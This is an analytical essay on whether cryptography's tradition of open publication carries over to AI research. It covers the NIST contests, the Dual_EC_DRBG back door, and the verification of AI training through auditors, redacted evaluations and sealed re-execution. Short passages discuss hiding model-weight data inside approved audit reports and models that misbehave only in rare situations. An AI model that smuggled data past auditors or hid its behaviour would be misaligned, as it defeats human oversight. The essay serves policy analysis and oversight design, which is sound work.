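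Judging by the last two rows, NIST seems to have chosen worse than chance. Bernstein suspects that it favoured fast designs over safe ones, and he puts the odds of doing this badly by luck at less than 1%. That figure probably overstates the case against NIST. If we take the 12 later failures as given, a random choice of 28 entries would include at least ten of them about 4% of the time. The failures weren't independent either, because four of the ten used closely related mathematics and failed together. Researchers may also have attacked NIST's choices harder than the other entries. Bernstein had a stake in the outcome because he helped design several entries, but he published his data, so anyone can redo the count.

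Two of the failures came very late. Rainbow, a signature scheme whose basic design dated from 2005, was a finalist when Ward Beullens showed in 2022 that an ordinary laptop could recover a secret key in 53 hours on average. That July, NIST kept SIKE, a key-agreement method, for a fourth round of study. A few weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke one version in about ten minutes on a single processor core. Decru and a different co-author later broke a larger version in 11 seconds.

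SIKE's underlying method had been public for 11 years, and the attack used a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani had published in 1997. Everything needed to break SIKE was therefore already public, but few people knew both the cryptography and the mathematics behind the theorem well enough to combine them. This seriously limits the argument that having many readers makes a published design safer, because years without a successful attack mean less when only a handful of people have the background to find one.

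Open review also tests only what designers publish. Bernstein points out on the cr.yp.to blog (2026) that many security failures come from software bugs that no specification would reveal.

### HAWK and the cost of a good attacker

HAWK, another signature scheme, entered a further NIST contest that opened in 2022. It survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Then Claude Mythos Preview, working with an Anthropic researcher who did not specialize in the field, found a serious attack in about 60 hours. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports a computing cost of roughly $100,000.

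HAWK hides its secret in the shape of a lattice. Researchers had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice would help an attacker, but they hadn't established whether anyone could find one in HAWK's. Several copies of the model worked on the problem together. One dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible, but another made it work. The attack reduced the number of steps needed to recover a key for the smallest version of HAWK from about 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended strength, which would make it too inefficient to compete.

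Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June 2026 and published it on 28 July. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the designers confirmed the result and withdrew HAWK the next day.

Human reviewers would probably have caught the flaw before long, but the AI built on published work to find it first. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. Daan van Gent, who had worked on one of them, thinks only a modest step was missing. Another person reached similar results later the same week.

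Even so, $100,000 is little to pay for a test that two years of expert review had not provided. If this kind of attack becomes routine, a scheme that survives it will deserve more confidence than HAWK did in early 2026. Checking the attacks may become harder than finding them. Anthropic could confirm the HAWK attack by running it, but nobody can run the model's attack on weakened AES, and two researchers needed nearly a month to satisfy themselves that it was correct.

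### A standard with room for a back door

The designers of SIKE and HAWK made honest mistakes, so Dual_EC_DRBG is a better test of whether openness catches bad faith. It was a random number generator that the NSA had promoted, and NIST included it in a standard in June 2006. Computers use such generators to make encryption keys, so anyone who can predict the output can read the encrypted messages.

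Dual_EC_DRBG relied on points on an elliptic curve. It is easy to multiply such a point by a whole number but infeasible to work backwards from the result to the number. The standard fixed two public points, P and Q. The generator also kept a secret number, s, and at each step it did the following:

1. It multiplied P by s and took the new s from the result.
2. It multiplied Q by the new s and released most of that result as random output.

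In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, gave a short talk at a cryptography conference about how P and Q might be related. Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. An eavesdropper with d can take one block of output, try about 65,000 possibilities for the part that the generator held back, and so recover the point sQ. Then

d × sQ = s × dQ = sP

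and sP gives the generator's next secret number. From there the eavesdropper can predict everything it will produce.

Shumow and Ferguson chose their own points to show that this worked. They did not accuse anyone, and they couldn't have proved an accusation, because finding d from P and Q alone is the problem whose difficulty makes elliptic curves secure. Outsiders could see that there might be a back door, but not whether anybody knew d. NIST had published the whole generator but had not explained where the points came from. Critics had been in a similar position with the tables in DES, which turned out to be sound.

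The generator stayed in the standard for several more years. RSA Security had made it the default in a widely sold software toolkit in 2004, but many cryptographers assumed that nobody would use it, because it was slow and its output was slightly biased. The standard allowed users to generate their own points, but products that needed government certification had to use the official ones. NIST had also come to depend on the NSA's advice about cryptography.

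A leak led NIST to withdraw the generator. In September 2013 newspapers reported on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, which described an NSA programme to weaken commercial encryption and pointed to this generator. Within days NIST advised people to stop using it, and RSA Security soon told its customers the same. That December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that made the generator its default. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products. NIST dropped the generator from its draft standard in 2014 and from the final version in 2015. Michael Wertheimer, a former research director at the NSA, wrote that year that the agency's failure to drop its support after the 2007 talk was "regrettable".

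The possible back door also endangered people the NSA was supposed to protect. Juniper Networks, an American company, had used the generator in its firewalls with a different Q. In 2015 Juniper disclosed that someone had tampered with its code, and researchers found that the intruder had replaced Q in 2012. Whoever did this could probably read traffic passing through the firewalls.

Outsiders could identify the danger only because the design was public, and they did so 14 months after NIST published the standard. But nobody in authority acted for another six years, and then only after a leak. A stricter rule might have worked better. If NIST had made the designers derive both points from a public phrase by a fixed procedure, they could not have planted a back door this way, and nobody would have needed to guess their motives.

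### What spies and police say they lost

The government defended export controls by arguing that encryption would help foreign targets hide. A State Department official told the court in Bernstein's case that armies, terrorists and drug smugglers used encryption to conceal their messages. That was surely true, and free publication of AES gave all of them an excellent cipher. But the NSA has not published an estimate of what it can no longer read, probably for the same reason that it would not say whether it could break DES.

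An internal newsletter suggests how some NSA staff felt about public research. An agency cryptographer who attended the Eurocrypt conference in 1992 wrote in it that there was "almost nothing at Eurocrypt to interest us (this is good news!)". Aaronson, in *What does the NSA think of academic cryptographers?*, warns against treating one opinionated employee's jokes as policy, but the cryptographer plainly regarded useful public research as a loss to the agency and thought there was little of it that year.

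The figures police have offered are not very reliable. The FBI said that in a single year encryption had kept it out of about 7,800 phones and other devices that it had legal authority to search. In 2018 it admitted that it had counted many devices more than once, and the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. Some of those devices could still be linked to serious crimes that went unsolved.

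*Reflecting on the moral character of cryptographic work*, by alinush, revisits an essay in which the cryptographer Phillip Rogaway argued that the FBI was wrong to set privacy against security, because privacy protects people as often as it hinders the police. The benefits are as hard to measure as the losses. A study that NIST commissioned in 2018 put the economic value of AES at $250 billion or more over two decades, but the estimate depends on a guess about what companies would have used without it. They might well have managed with a slower public cipher, such as Triple DES, which applies DES three times.

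### Trust in ciphers and trust in institutions

The open contests improved security by producing AES and eliminating dozens of weak designs, most of them before anyone depended on them. Their effect on trust was more mixed.

People came to place great trust in AES itself. In 2003 the US government approved it for top secret information, so the NSA was relying on a Belgian design that every foreign intelligence service could study. SKIPJACK had also been a sound cipher for its time, but few people outside the government wanted it. The failures of SIKE, Rainbow and HAWK caused little bitterness, since their designers had hidden nothing and had invited the attacks.

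Trust in the institutions has been harder to earn. In 2016, after the Snowden leak, NIST published principles for developing standards, including openness and transparency. But its post-quantum contest placed heavier duties on the entrants than on NIST itself. According to Bernstein, NIST did not explain how it had decided to drop 17 of the entries that nobody had broken in the first round, and he had to sue under freedom of information law to obtain some of its documents.

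Governments can also influence a field through funding, without censoring anything. In 1996 the NSA tried to stop the National Science Foundation from giving Rogaway a grant. The official in charge refused and told him about it. Among papers at the main American cryptography conference that credited external American funding, fewer than 15% named the Defense Department between 2000 and 2010, compared with 65% from 2012 to 2015. Open publication does not reveal what research went undone because nobody would pay for it.

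## How far does the cryptography record apply to AI?

The open contests' publication rules applied only to people who chose to enter. NIST could require Rijndael's designers to publish their whole cipher, but nobody could make the NSA reveal what it knew about breaking ciphers. GCHQ revealed Clifford Cocks's discovery voluntarily, after 24 years. Cryptography's record therefore shows what happens when outsiders may publish freely, or when a standards body makes publication a condition of entry. It includes no case in which the field's most advanced organisation had to show its work to rivals.

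The equivalent of mandated openness would have been a treaty obliging the NSA and its Soviet counterpart to publish all their research on codes. The success of AES is weak evidence of how such a treaty would have worked, because Rijndael's designers gave up almost nothing by publishing and stood to gain worldwide recognition. Under the treaty, the NSA would have lost much of its ability to read foreign messages. Frontier AI companies are closer to the NSA's position because publishing would give away the methods that keep them ahead.

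Plan A resembles the contests in one respect: a company would have to accept the duty to publish before it could use a licensed research data centre, just as entrants had to accept NIST's terms. But a cryptographer who disliked those terms could stay out, whereas an AI company that refused would have no legal way to get enough chips. Unwilling participants have more reason to hide things, and the contests never tested how well openness works on them.

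### Testing a design and building from it

Plan A would publish the methods and guard the weights, which resembles Kerckhoffs's principle, but weights aren't much like a key. Someone who knows how AES works can make a new key, but it won't open anyone else's messages, whereas knowing how a company trains its models is enough, given the chips and data, to make new weights that do much the same things as the company's own.

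Publishing a cipher also lets others use it. A foreign army can protect its messages with AES, which is what the NSA had feared from public research. But a better cipher mostly makes its owner harder to spy on, while a more capable AI model could also help its owner attack other people.

Bostrom distinguishes several kinds of openness in AI: openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. Code, science and data help a reader build a model, while the others mostly help a reader judge one, though safety techniques can sometimes do both.

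Safety cases are probably the AI research most like a published cipher. A critic who finds a flaw in a safety case learns something important about the model without necessarily learning how to train it. Evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves, are similar, but publishing a test can ruin it because developers can then train models to pass it. Developers could publish their methods and results but keep some test questions private.

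Flaws in safeguards are a harder case. Hall and colleagues point out that a flaw exists whether or not anyone describes it, so hiding it doesn't stop an attacker from finding it. Security researchers now usually tell the maker about a flaw before they tell the public. This works when a model runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can fix it for everyone at once, but it works badly for an open-weight model, because the developer can't repair copies people have already downloaded.

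Architectures, optimizers and training recipes help others build models. Records of a model's reasoning do too, since imitators can use them as training data, but auditors also need them as evidence.

Failure is also much easier to recognize in cryptography than in AI. An attacker who recovers a cipher's key has plainly broken it, but no comparable test shows that a training method has made a model untrustworthy. Hall and colleagues suggest that AI researchers borrow cryptography's threat model, a written statement of which attacks a system should withstand, under what assumptions, and which attacks it doesn't cover. They think AI researchers have been better at describing what their systems guarantee than what they don't. A safety case with a proper threat model would give critics specific claims to refute.

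Critics would still need permission to test AI products. According to Hall and colleagues, the terms of service of many products prohibit or discourage such testing, and some researchers have been told to redact their findings. For this kind of research, the history of cryptography supports more openness than AI companies now allow.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

AI researchers were already borrowing arguments from computer security when Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned that the two fields might differ. They proposed judging a publication by how much it helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. In their framework, the help to each group depends on who would have obtained the knowledge anyway and who can understand and apply it. The help to defenders also depends on how many people will look for a solution, whether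 an effective one exists, and how hard it is to spread.

The table applies these questions to Anthropic's lattice attack and to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI held back the largest version for nine months, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews.

| Question | Lattice attack, 2026 | GPT-2, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get the knowledge anyway? | Perhaps, since OpenAI's work had already led to a different attack on similar lattices | Many would, since two master's students at Brown University soon replicated the model |
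| Could attackers use it? | No, because even a large quantum computer would be far too slow | Yes, although they would find the text hard to direct |
| Would defenders have known anyway, and could they use it? | They did not know, and experts could study the proofs at once | They knew the danger, and could use the model to train detectors |
| Who would work on a solution? | Cryptographers and standards bodies | AI researchers and large online platforms |
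| Does an effective solution exist? | Yes, including stronger settings and different mathematics | Only in part, because attackers can learn to evade detectors |
| How hard is it to spread? | Slow, but organisations are already replacing their encryption | Very hard, because readers would have to change how they judge text |

The case for publication is easy to make for the lattice attack but much less clear for GPT-2, mainly because of the last two rows of the table. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, to study defences, and its results give a reason not to give everyone the team's detector. When the team used the detector to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect, unless the team retrained the detector on many of them.

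Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Programmers can often patch a flaw within weeks, but AI misuse tends to exploit useful habits that people can't easily give up. For example, people recognise each other by voice, and criminals had already exploited this by using synthetic speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone.

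Later evidence has been mixed. When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, so the delay may have achieved little. But Shevlane and Dafoe had advised researchers to judge a whole line of work rather than a single paper, and later language models were far easier to direct. In 2023 OpenAI also withdrew its tool for detecting AI-written text because it was too inaccurate.

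A bigger change is in who benefits from publication. Shevlane and Dafoe expected it to matter most to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use an idea but not to discover it. In 2020 they thought very few people outside the AI research community could come up with the original ideas. The attack on HAWK suggests that AI models have made some discoveries much easier, so strong laboratories may need other people's papers less. The same models can help a weaker group turn a paper into working code, so publication may matter more to such groups than it used to.

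Some of those readers will be careless rather than hostile. Wasil and colleagues argue that publishing to everyone favours the least cautious developers, who may also be the most likely to deploy a powerful model.

Researchers sometimes defend publishing a risky paper by saying that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument and say researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. That is also the right question to ask about a mandate, because a mandate would make one decision for everyone.

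However, their framework can't determine whether a mandate is worthwhile, because it counts only deliberate misuse and defences against it. It leaves out arms races and outsiders' ability to see what laboratories are doing, which Shevlane and Dafoe consider necessary for holding laboratories accountable. Governments would learn from a negative result how much security they were giving up for that ability, but they might still consider the mandate worthwhile.

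### Who keeps the secret, and for how long

In cryptography, a government agency wanted secrecy, while professors wanted to publish and companies wanted to sell. Companies that were losing foreign sales helped end the export controls. In AI, companies keep most of the secrets, so a campaign for mandatory publication would lack the support of the strongest companies. The law might not help the campaign either, because an AI company could challenge forced publication under the First Amendment, which Daniel Bernstein relied on to defend his right to publish.

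Government and industry may also now want to keep the same things secret. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have restricted access to the cryptographic weaknesses they found and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used systems. They oppose restrictions on the research itself.

The main difference in favour of publishing AI research is that it takes more resources to use than published cryptography. A competent programmer can implement AES from its specification and run it on a cheap chip, so governments had no practical way to control who used it. Training a frontier model takes a large data centre, which inspectors can find, although looking for data centres won't catch people who improve existing models with methods that need little computing power.

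The speed of repair varies within both fields. Martin reports that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and that people with automatic updates will get it without doing anything. Older equipment takes far longer to update. According to Matishak and Martin, a June 2026 executive order gives American agencies until 2035 to finish the switch, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems.

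These repair times help to show when independent rediscovery makes secrecy futile. Suppose that outsiders make discoveries at a steady rate and take T years on average to find a particular attack. The attack stays secret throughout a repair that takes F years with probability

e^(−F/T)

If T is one year, the secret has a 92% chance of lasting the month it takes to patch software, but only a 2% chance of lasting the four years it takes to change encryption. If T is 16 years, about the length of the lead on differential cryptanalysis, the chance of lasting four years rises to 78%. Even a secret that is unlikely to last can be useful, because organisations can protect their most important systems first, as Anthropic and OpenAI plan to do.

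A better training method differs from a security flaw in that there is usually nothing to repair. Keeping it secret delays other developers, but the delay makes people safer only if somebody uses the time to test models, prepare defences or agree on rules.

### Does secrecy harm the organisation that keeps it?

The comparison so far has covered how secrecy harms outsiders. Kantrowitz (1989), an engineering professor at Dartmouth College who had chaired an industrial research laboratory, argued in *The Weapon of Openness* that it also damages the organisation that practises it. Organisations can correct ordinary mistakes without embarrassing anyone powerful, but they struggle to correct "cherished errors", which powerful people want to protect. A critic in open science can attack such an error in a journal, but in a secret project the dispute becomes a political fight, which the more powerful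 side usually wins.

Kantrowitz thought this corruption would spread gradually, as people saw colleagues use secrecy to advance their careers and get away with it. A new organisation could therefore do well in secret for a while, especially in wartime, if it recruited people who had learned good habits in open science. He thought the Second World War had given secrecy a better reputation than it deserved.

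Kantrowitz also used Inman's argument against public cryptography to argue for it. The NSA feared that a handful of academics would teach foreign governments things their own secret agencies would miss. Kantrowitz asked whether small open programmes, if they could outdo other countries' secret agencies, might also outdo the NSA. He thought the United States needed public research to learn of weaknesses in its own codes.

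The argument shows that open researchers can find things that secret ones miss, but not that a country with open research gains more from it than its rivals do. A review, *thoughts on the weapon of openness*, objects that Kantrowitz gives few examples and cites even fewer sources. It adds that private companies routinely develop products in secret without failing in the way he describes.

In the discussion of the review, one reader accepted that secrecy has drawbacks but doubted that they keep growing. The NSA and many defence contractors have worked in secret for decades, and the reader saw no sign that these organisations were dramatically worse in the 1980s than in the 1950s. The reader also cited striking successes of secrecy, such as the long lead on differential cryptanalysis and the atomic scientists' restraint about publishing, which in their view gave the Manhattan Project a decisive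 lead.

Both examples need qualifying. The lead on differential cryptanalysis depended partly on IBM's agreement to keep quiet, and the atomic scientists' silence tipped off Georgy Flyorov. But Kantrowitz's critics seem right that nobody has shown that secretive agencies get steadily worse. The NSA's record fits a more modest version of his argument, in which secrecy makes certain errors hard to correct. The agency underestimated public-key cryptography, and it kept supporting Dual_EC_DRBG for years after outsiders pointed out the danger.

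Frontier AI companies haven't been secretive long enough to test the theory. They recruited many of their researchers from an open field and began withholding much more only in 2023, so Kantrowitz would have expected them to be doing well. Unlike the NSA, they also have customers, whom they can lose if their models perform badly. But customers may not notice a model that behaves badly only in rare, dangerous situations, so a company could succeed commercially while clinging to a mistaken belief about safety.

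Kantrowitz wanted governments to fund open research alongside secret programmes, not to make those programmes publish, and he accepted secrecy for things like submarine positions. Open research worked well in cryptography, where a few mathematicians with little equipment could rival a huge agency. It would be harder in AI because independent researchers rarely have enough chips to study frontier training, so they would need access to the companies' models or to publicly funded data centres.

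### What carries over from cryptography

The case for outside criticism is least affected by these differences. Outsiders broke ciphers that capable designers and expert panels had thought secure, and they could also find flaws in AI safety cases and evaluations. They would need a clear definition of failure and, as SIKE's long survival showed, the right expertise.

Unexplained secrecy about AI research would also damage trust, as it did in cryptography. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) describes how the lack of detail about the research in December 2026 led to rumours that banks and much of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*, the cryptographer Eamonn Postlethwaite listed three possible explanations: a new attack,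 a better attack for quantum computers, or a better way to correct quantum computers' errors. He could not tell from public information which was right. Two days later the companies disclosed that the weaknesses were mathematical, which seemed to rule out the third, but they still did not name the affected systems. The companies may have been right to withhold the details, but rivals under an AI agreement would find assurances without such details even harder to accept.

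Cryptography also gives a good reason not to base policy on a forecast of how long a secret will last. Leads ranged from a few months to about 16 years, and the agencies couldn't tell in advance how long a lead would last.

The claim that publication does little harm to security does not carry over from cryptography to AI. The academic ideas that worried Inman were largely defensive and spread slowly, whereas AI methods can spread within months, as Muon did, and may make their users more capable of attack. Governments would have to judge the effects of AI methods separately, probably one kind of research at a time.

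The cryptography record does not show that compulsory disclosure would build confidence between rivals or expose a covert project. The closest case is the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, whose published design let outsiders suspect a backdoor but not prove that one existed. NIST's contests never required anyone to prove that they had no other ciphers, whereas an AI agreement would depend on rivals proving that they had no hidden AI projects.

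## Can rivals verify enough without publishing everything?

An AI agreement would need a count of chips even if developers published their research, because rivals can't find a hidden data centre by reading papers. Full publication is therefore justified only if rivals can learn something from it about the declared sites that they couldn't learn from more limited disclosure. Developers already make several kinds of limited disclosure, although nobody designed them for checking compliance with a treaty.

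### What the law already requires

| Law | What the public gets | What officials get | What stays confidential | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | Incident reports, usually within 15 days, and summaries of risks from models in internal use | Trade secrets and security-sensitive details | In force since January 2026 |
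| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Incident reports within 72 hours | Much the same as in California | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | A summary of the training data | On request, documents covering the training method and the computing used, plus incident reports for the most capable models | Nearly all of the technical documents | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

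SB 53 covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer that cuts something from a published document must describe the kind of material it removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. The verification part is less developed, since the state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation but the law doesn't provide for inspectors in data centres. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as centring on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

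The European rules come closest to supporting a limit on training runs. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks when a model passes 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can demand the figures. But the developer counts the operations itself, and the Commission can't pass trade secrets on to a rival company or government.

In Washington, the main commitments are voluntary. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. According to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026), the Trump administration had declined as of September to publish its AI security framework, and groups on both the left and the right have asked for its release.

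Congress has not agreed on a law, so California may again act first. Lexie White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, describes a proposal from early December that combines transparency duties with limits on computing resources. Legislators also want independent safety auditors to work inside AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). Together, these measures would let California limit computing resources and have auditors check compliance on site, but neither would apply to a Chinese developer in China.

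### METR's trial with four companies

Outside assessment has gone further than the law requires. For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR sent a fixed list of questions to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Cotra recalls that METR's contacts passed the answers to their superiors, lawyers and communications staff reviewed them, and METR got back "a Very Official Response". The companies could redact anything they had shared. For months, only a very small group at METR could see all the material or discuss it.

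When asked, all four companies said that none of their models had an architecture that let them think in neuralese. These answers are worth having on record because any employee who knew that a company had lied could expose it. But the companies were describing themselves, and a rival government with doubts would want to see the architecture.

Outside reviewers can do more when they have a company's full argument. In May, METR (2026) also published a review of Anthropic's February risk report, in which Anthropic had argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Anthropic let METR publish this criticism and seems to have improved its argument as a result. However, METR was judging whether the evidence supported the conclusion,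 which is easier than finding out whether a company has left something out.

### Who edits the findings

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. Reuters found that both companies were privately seeking considerable control over what evaluators could publish.

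Their main worry was that embedded evaluators, who work inside a company, might take its secrets to a rival. The two sides discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. The second measure would protect secrets, but no evaluator could then compare two companies directly, which is what rivals under an agreement would most want. A person with experience of such dealings told Reuters that companies' most valuable secrets can overlap with the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

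Both companies disputed parts of this account (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). Anthropic said its established evaluators choose their own methods and decide what to publish. Anthropic keeps a right to approve reports from new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports, but usually removes confidential details and lets evaluators disclose when the cuts are large. One of Reuters's sources thought Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

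Another problem is who pays the evaluators. Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting company, to embed evaluators at Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

In mid-October six METR staff began work at Anthropic with access much like an employee's. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), the company can't veto their conclusions. It can still remove evidence, and explains that some information relevant to safety could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". An inspector would need compute and training information to check a limit on training runs.

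How much a company removes seems to depend on the subject. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it, but Anthropic cut nothing. Two weeks later, under the new terms, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had also seen far more confidential material for this study than for the earlier review, so there was more to remove. Still, it is easy to see why a company would let people read about its models' misbehaviour but not about how it improves them.

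METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence that were missing. Most of the staff involved thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research, but were substantially uncertain about this. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

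The access gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just under two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low. It also found it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An honest company close to a limit can still choose wording that leaves the wrong impression, and an outsider with the private numbers can correct it without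 revealing how the technology works.

A British parliamentary committee then asked for the unredacted study, and Anthropic refused. Pip White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, conceded that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company keeps under review. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day, 4 December, asking for a confidential copy within a week. Every alternative to full publication depends on the distinction he drew, that a company can have a good reason not to publish something but no good reason to keep it from an inspector.

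### Resident auditors from both sides

Filtered transparency would make that distinction a rule. In the AI Futures Project's version, researchers and their chips sit inside a guarded boundary, along with American and Chinese auditors who can see enough to verify the deal. Anything may enter, but only three things may leave: finished weights going to the inference centres, reports that both sides have approved, and the people who work there.

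Each government has to trust only its own auditors, which is much better than trusting a firm that the inspected company chose and paid, but the public has to trust both teams. Because both sides approve the reports, either can block one that embarrasses it. If American auditors suppressed a report about an American company, their Chinese colleagues could still tell Beijing, and Beijing could retaliate. But Beijing couldn't show anyone else the evidence, so other countries would hear only its accusation and the American denial.

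The approved reports could also leak secrets, and the AI Futures Project worries that someone could hide pieces of a model's weights in them. For ordinary reports, the risk to weights looks small. Thirty pages of plain text take up about 90 kilobytes. If 1% of that, or 900 bytes, carried a hidden message, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take more than a billion reports. But 900 bytes could hold about 150 words, enough for the central idea of a new training method, although more would still leak through what researchers remember.

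Governments could let more people, including academics and rival developers, read the research under a duty of confidence without publishing it. Companies would then audit one another. But governments would choose the experts, and might choose agreeable ones. Each additional reader could also pass on what she remembers.

Strict algorithmic security, by contrast, lets nothing leave the site except a daily "yes" or "no" verdict and the weights bound for inference centres. The verdict contains so little information that it could hardly leak a method, but it also leaves the governments knowing very little. They would be handing the decision to auditors they couldn't question, who would live for long periods alongside the people they were supposed to police. If the auditors were lenient, or a company deceived them, nobody outside would have the evidence to notice.

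Few researchers would accept permanent confinement, so they would probably rotate. A researcher who left after a year on site would take both old and recent ideas with her, unless she spent her last months away from current work. Strict security would then start to work like a delay in the release of ideas.

### Publishing later

A government could openly require developers to publish their research after a fixed delay. To stop them from rewriting their records before release, the rule could also require them to publish a fingerprint of each day's files that same day. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string that a computer calculates from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a completely different string. Once a developer released the files, anyone could recalculate the fingerprints and check that they matched. This would reveal later edits, but a developer could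 still leave a training run out of the files from the start without being caught.

The delay has to be short enough to deter cheating. In the first section's worked example, a limit held only if rivals discovered breaches within six months, so if readers needed a month to go through the files, the delay could be no longer than five. The delay also has to be long enough that rivals don't get a method before they would have worked it out themselves. The best open-weight developers are about four months behind the leaders, so a five-month delay would narrowly meet both requirements. But this result is fragile, because the six-month figure came from invented payoffs and the four-month lag is an average across methods with different lags.

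Delaying publication would hold back a covert project less than it might appear. If progress continues at its historical rate of threefold a year and about two-thirds of it leaks, a five-month delay leaves the project with roughly 26% less effective computing than immediate publication would. That shortfall stays the same however long the deal lasts, while the advantage of filtered transparency grows each year because filtering reduces how much leaks.

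### Publishing the evidence about risk

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks it is too early to talk about verification. She thinks companies' claims about the danger of losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove, and that no company's claims cover all the important questions. She wants outside investigators to go into the companies, test hypotheses as scientists would, and publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Developers would not have to publish their training methods in full.

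She expects three groups to benefit. Companies could learn from one another's safety practices, which they now do mostly through public documents because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially awkward. Outside scientists, who have less to gain from speed, could join the argument over standards. Readers could judge the evaluators, since a lenient one would have to show its reasoning. They would still have to trust that evaluators weren't lying, but they could form their own view of hard questions.

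She complains that companies' published reports rarely contain enough practical detail for a competitor to copy, so the "evidence" in her proposal has to include some methods, at least for monitoring models and training them to behave. METR's investigation of a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, came close to what she wants. METR described its methods but withheld its prompts and code.

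METR's November study of Anthropic, published six weeks after her essay, is a harder case. Its conclusions were about risk, but the best evidence for them was also evidence about how Anthropic improves its models. The approach therefore seems promising for checking how models behave but weak for checking how fast a company is advancing, which is mostly what rivals in a race would want to know.

### Confirming a claim without seeing the research

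If a machine can check a developer's claim, an inspector may not need to read anything. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that the inspector has secrets too, such as private test questions. Ideally, the developer would supply the model, the inspector would supply the questions, and the machine would output only a score.

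The same idea could work for training. A check might run as follows:

1. Monitoring devices beside the chips log each job's start, end and chip-hours.
2. The developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals during training and gives inspectors their fingerprints.
3. The inspectors pick a few intervals at random after the run.
4. The developer loads the saved model, code and data for each interval into a sealed computer that both governments have examined.
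5. The computer repeats that stretch of training and reports only whether it arrived at the next saved copy.

Suppose a developer lied about 5% of the intervals in its run. If inspectors repeat 60 intervals chosen at random, they have about a 95% chance of catching at least one false interval. For a run of 1,000 intervals, this takes 6% of the original computing, and the inspectors never see the code.

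In practice, chips can add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different answers, so the sealed computer would have to compare the two copies inside and accept tiny differences. A developer might try to hide something within that tolerance. The sealed computer must also be free of tampering by either side. Each government would suspect the other's chips, much as cryptographers suspected the points in Dual_EC_DRBG, and a fault in the equipment could hide a breach or leak the weights. Nobody has yet run such a system between rivals at frontier scale.

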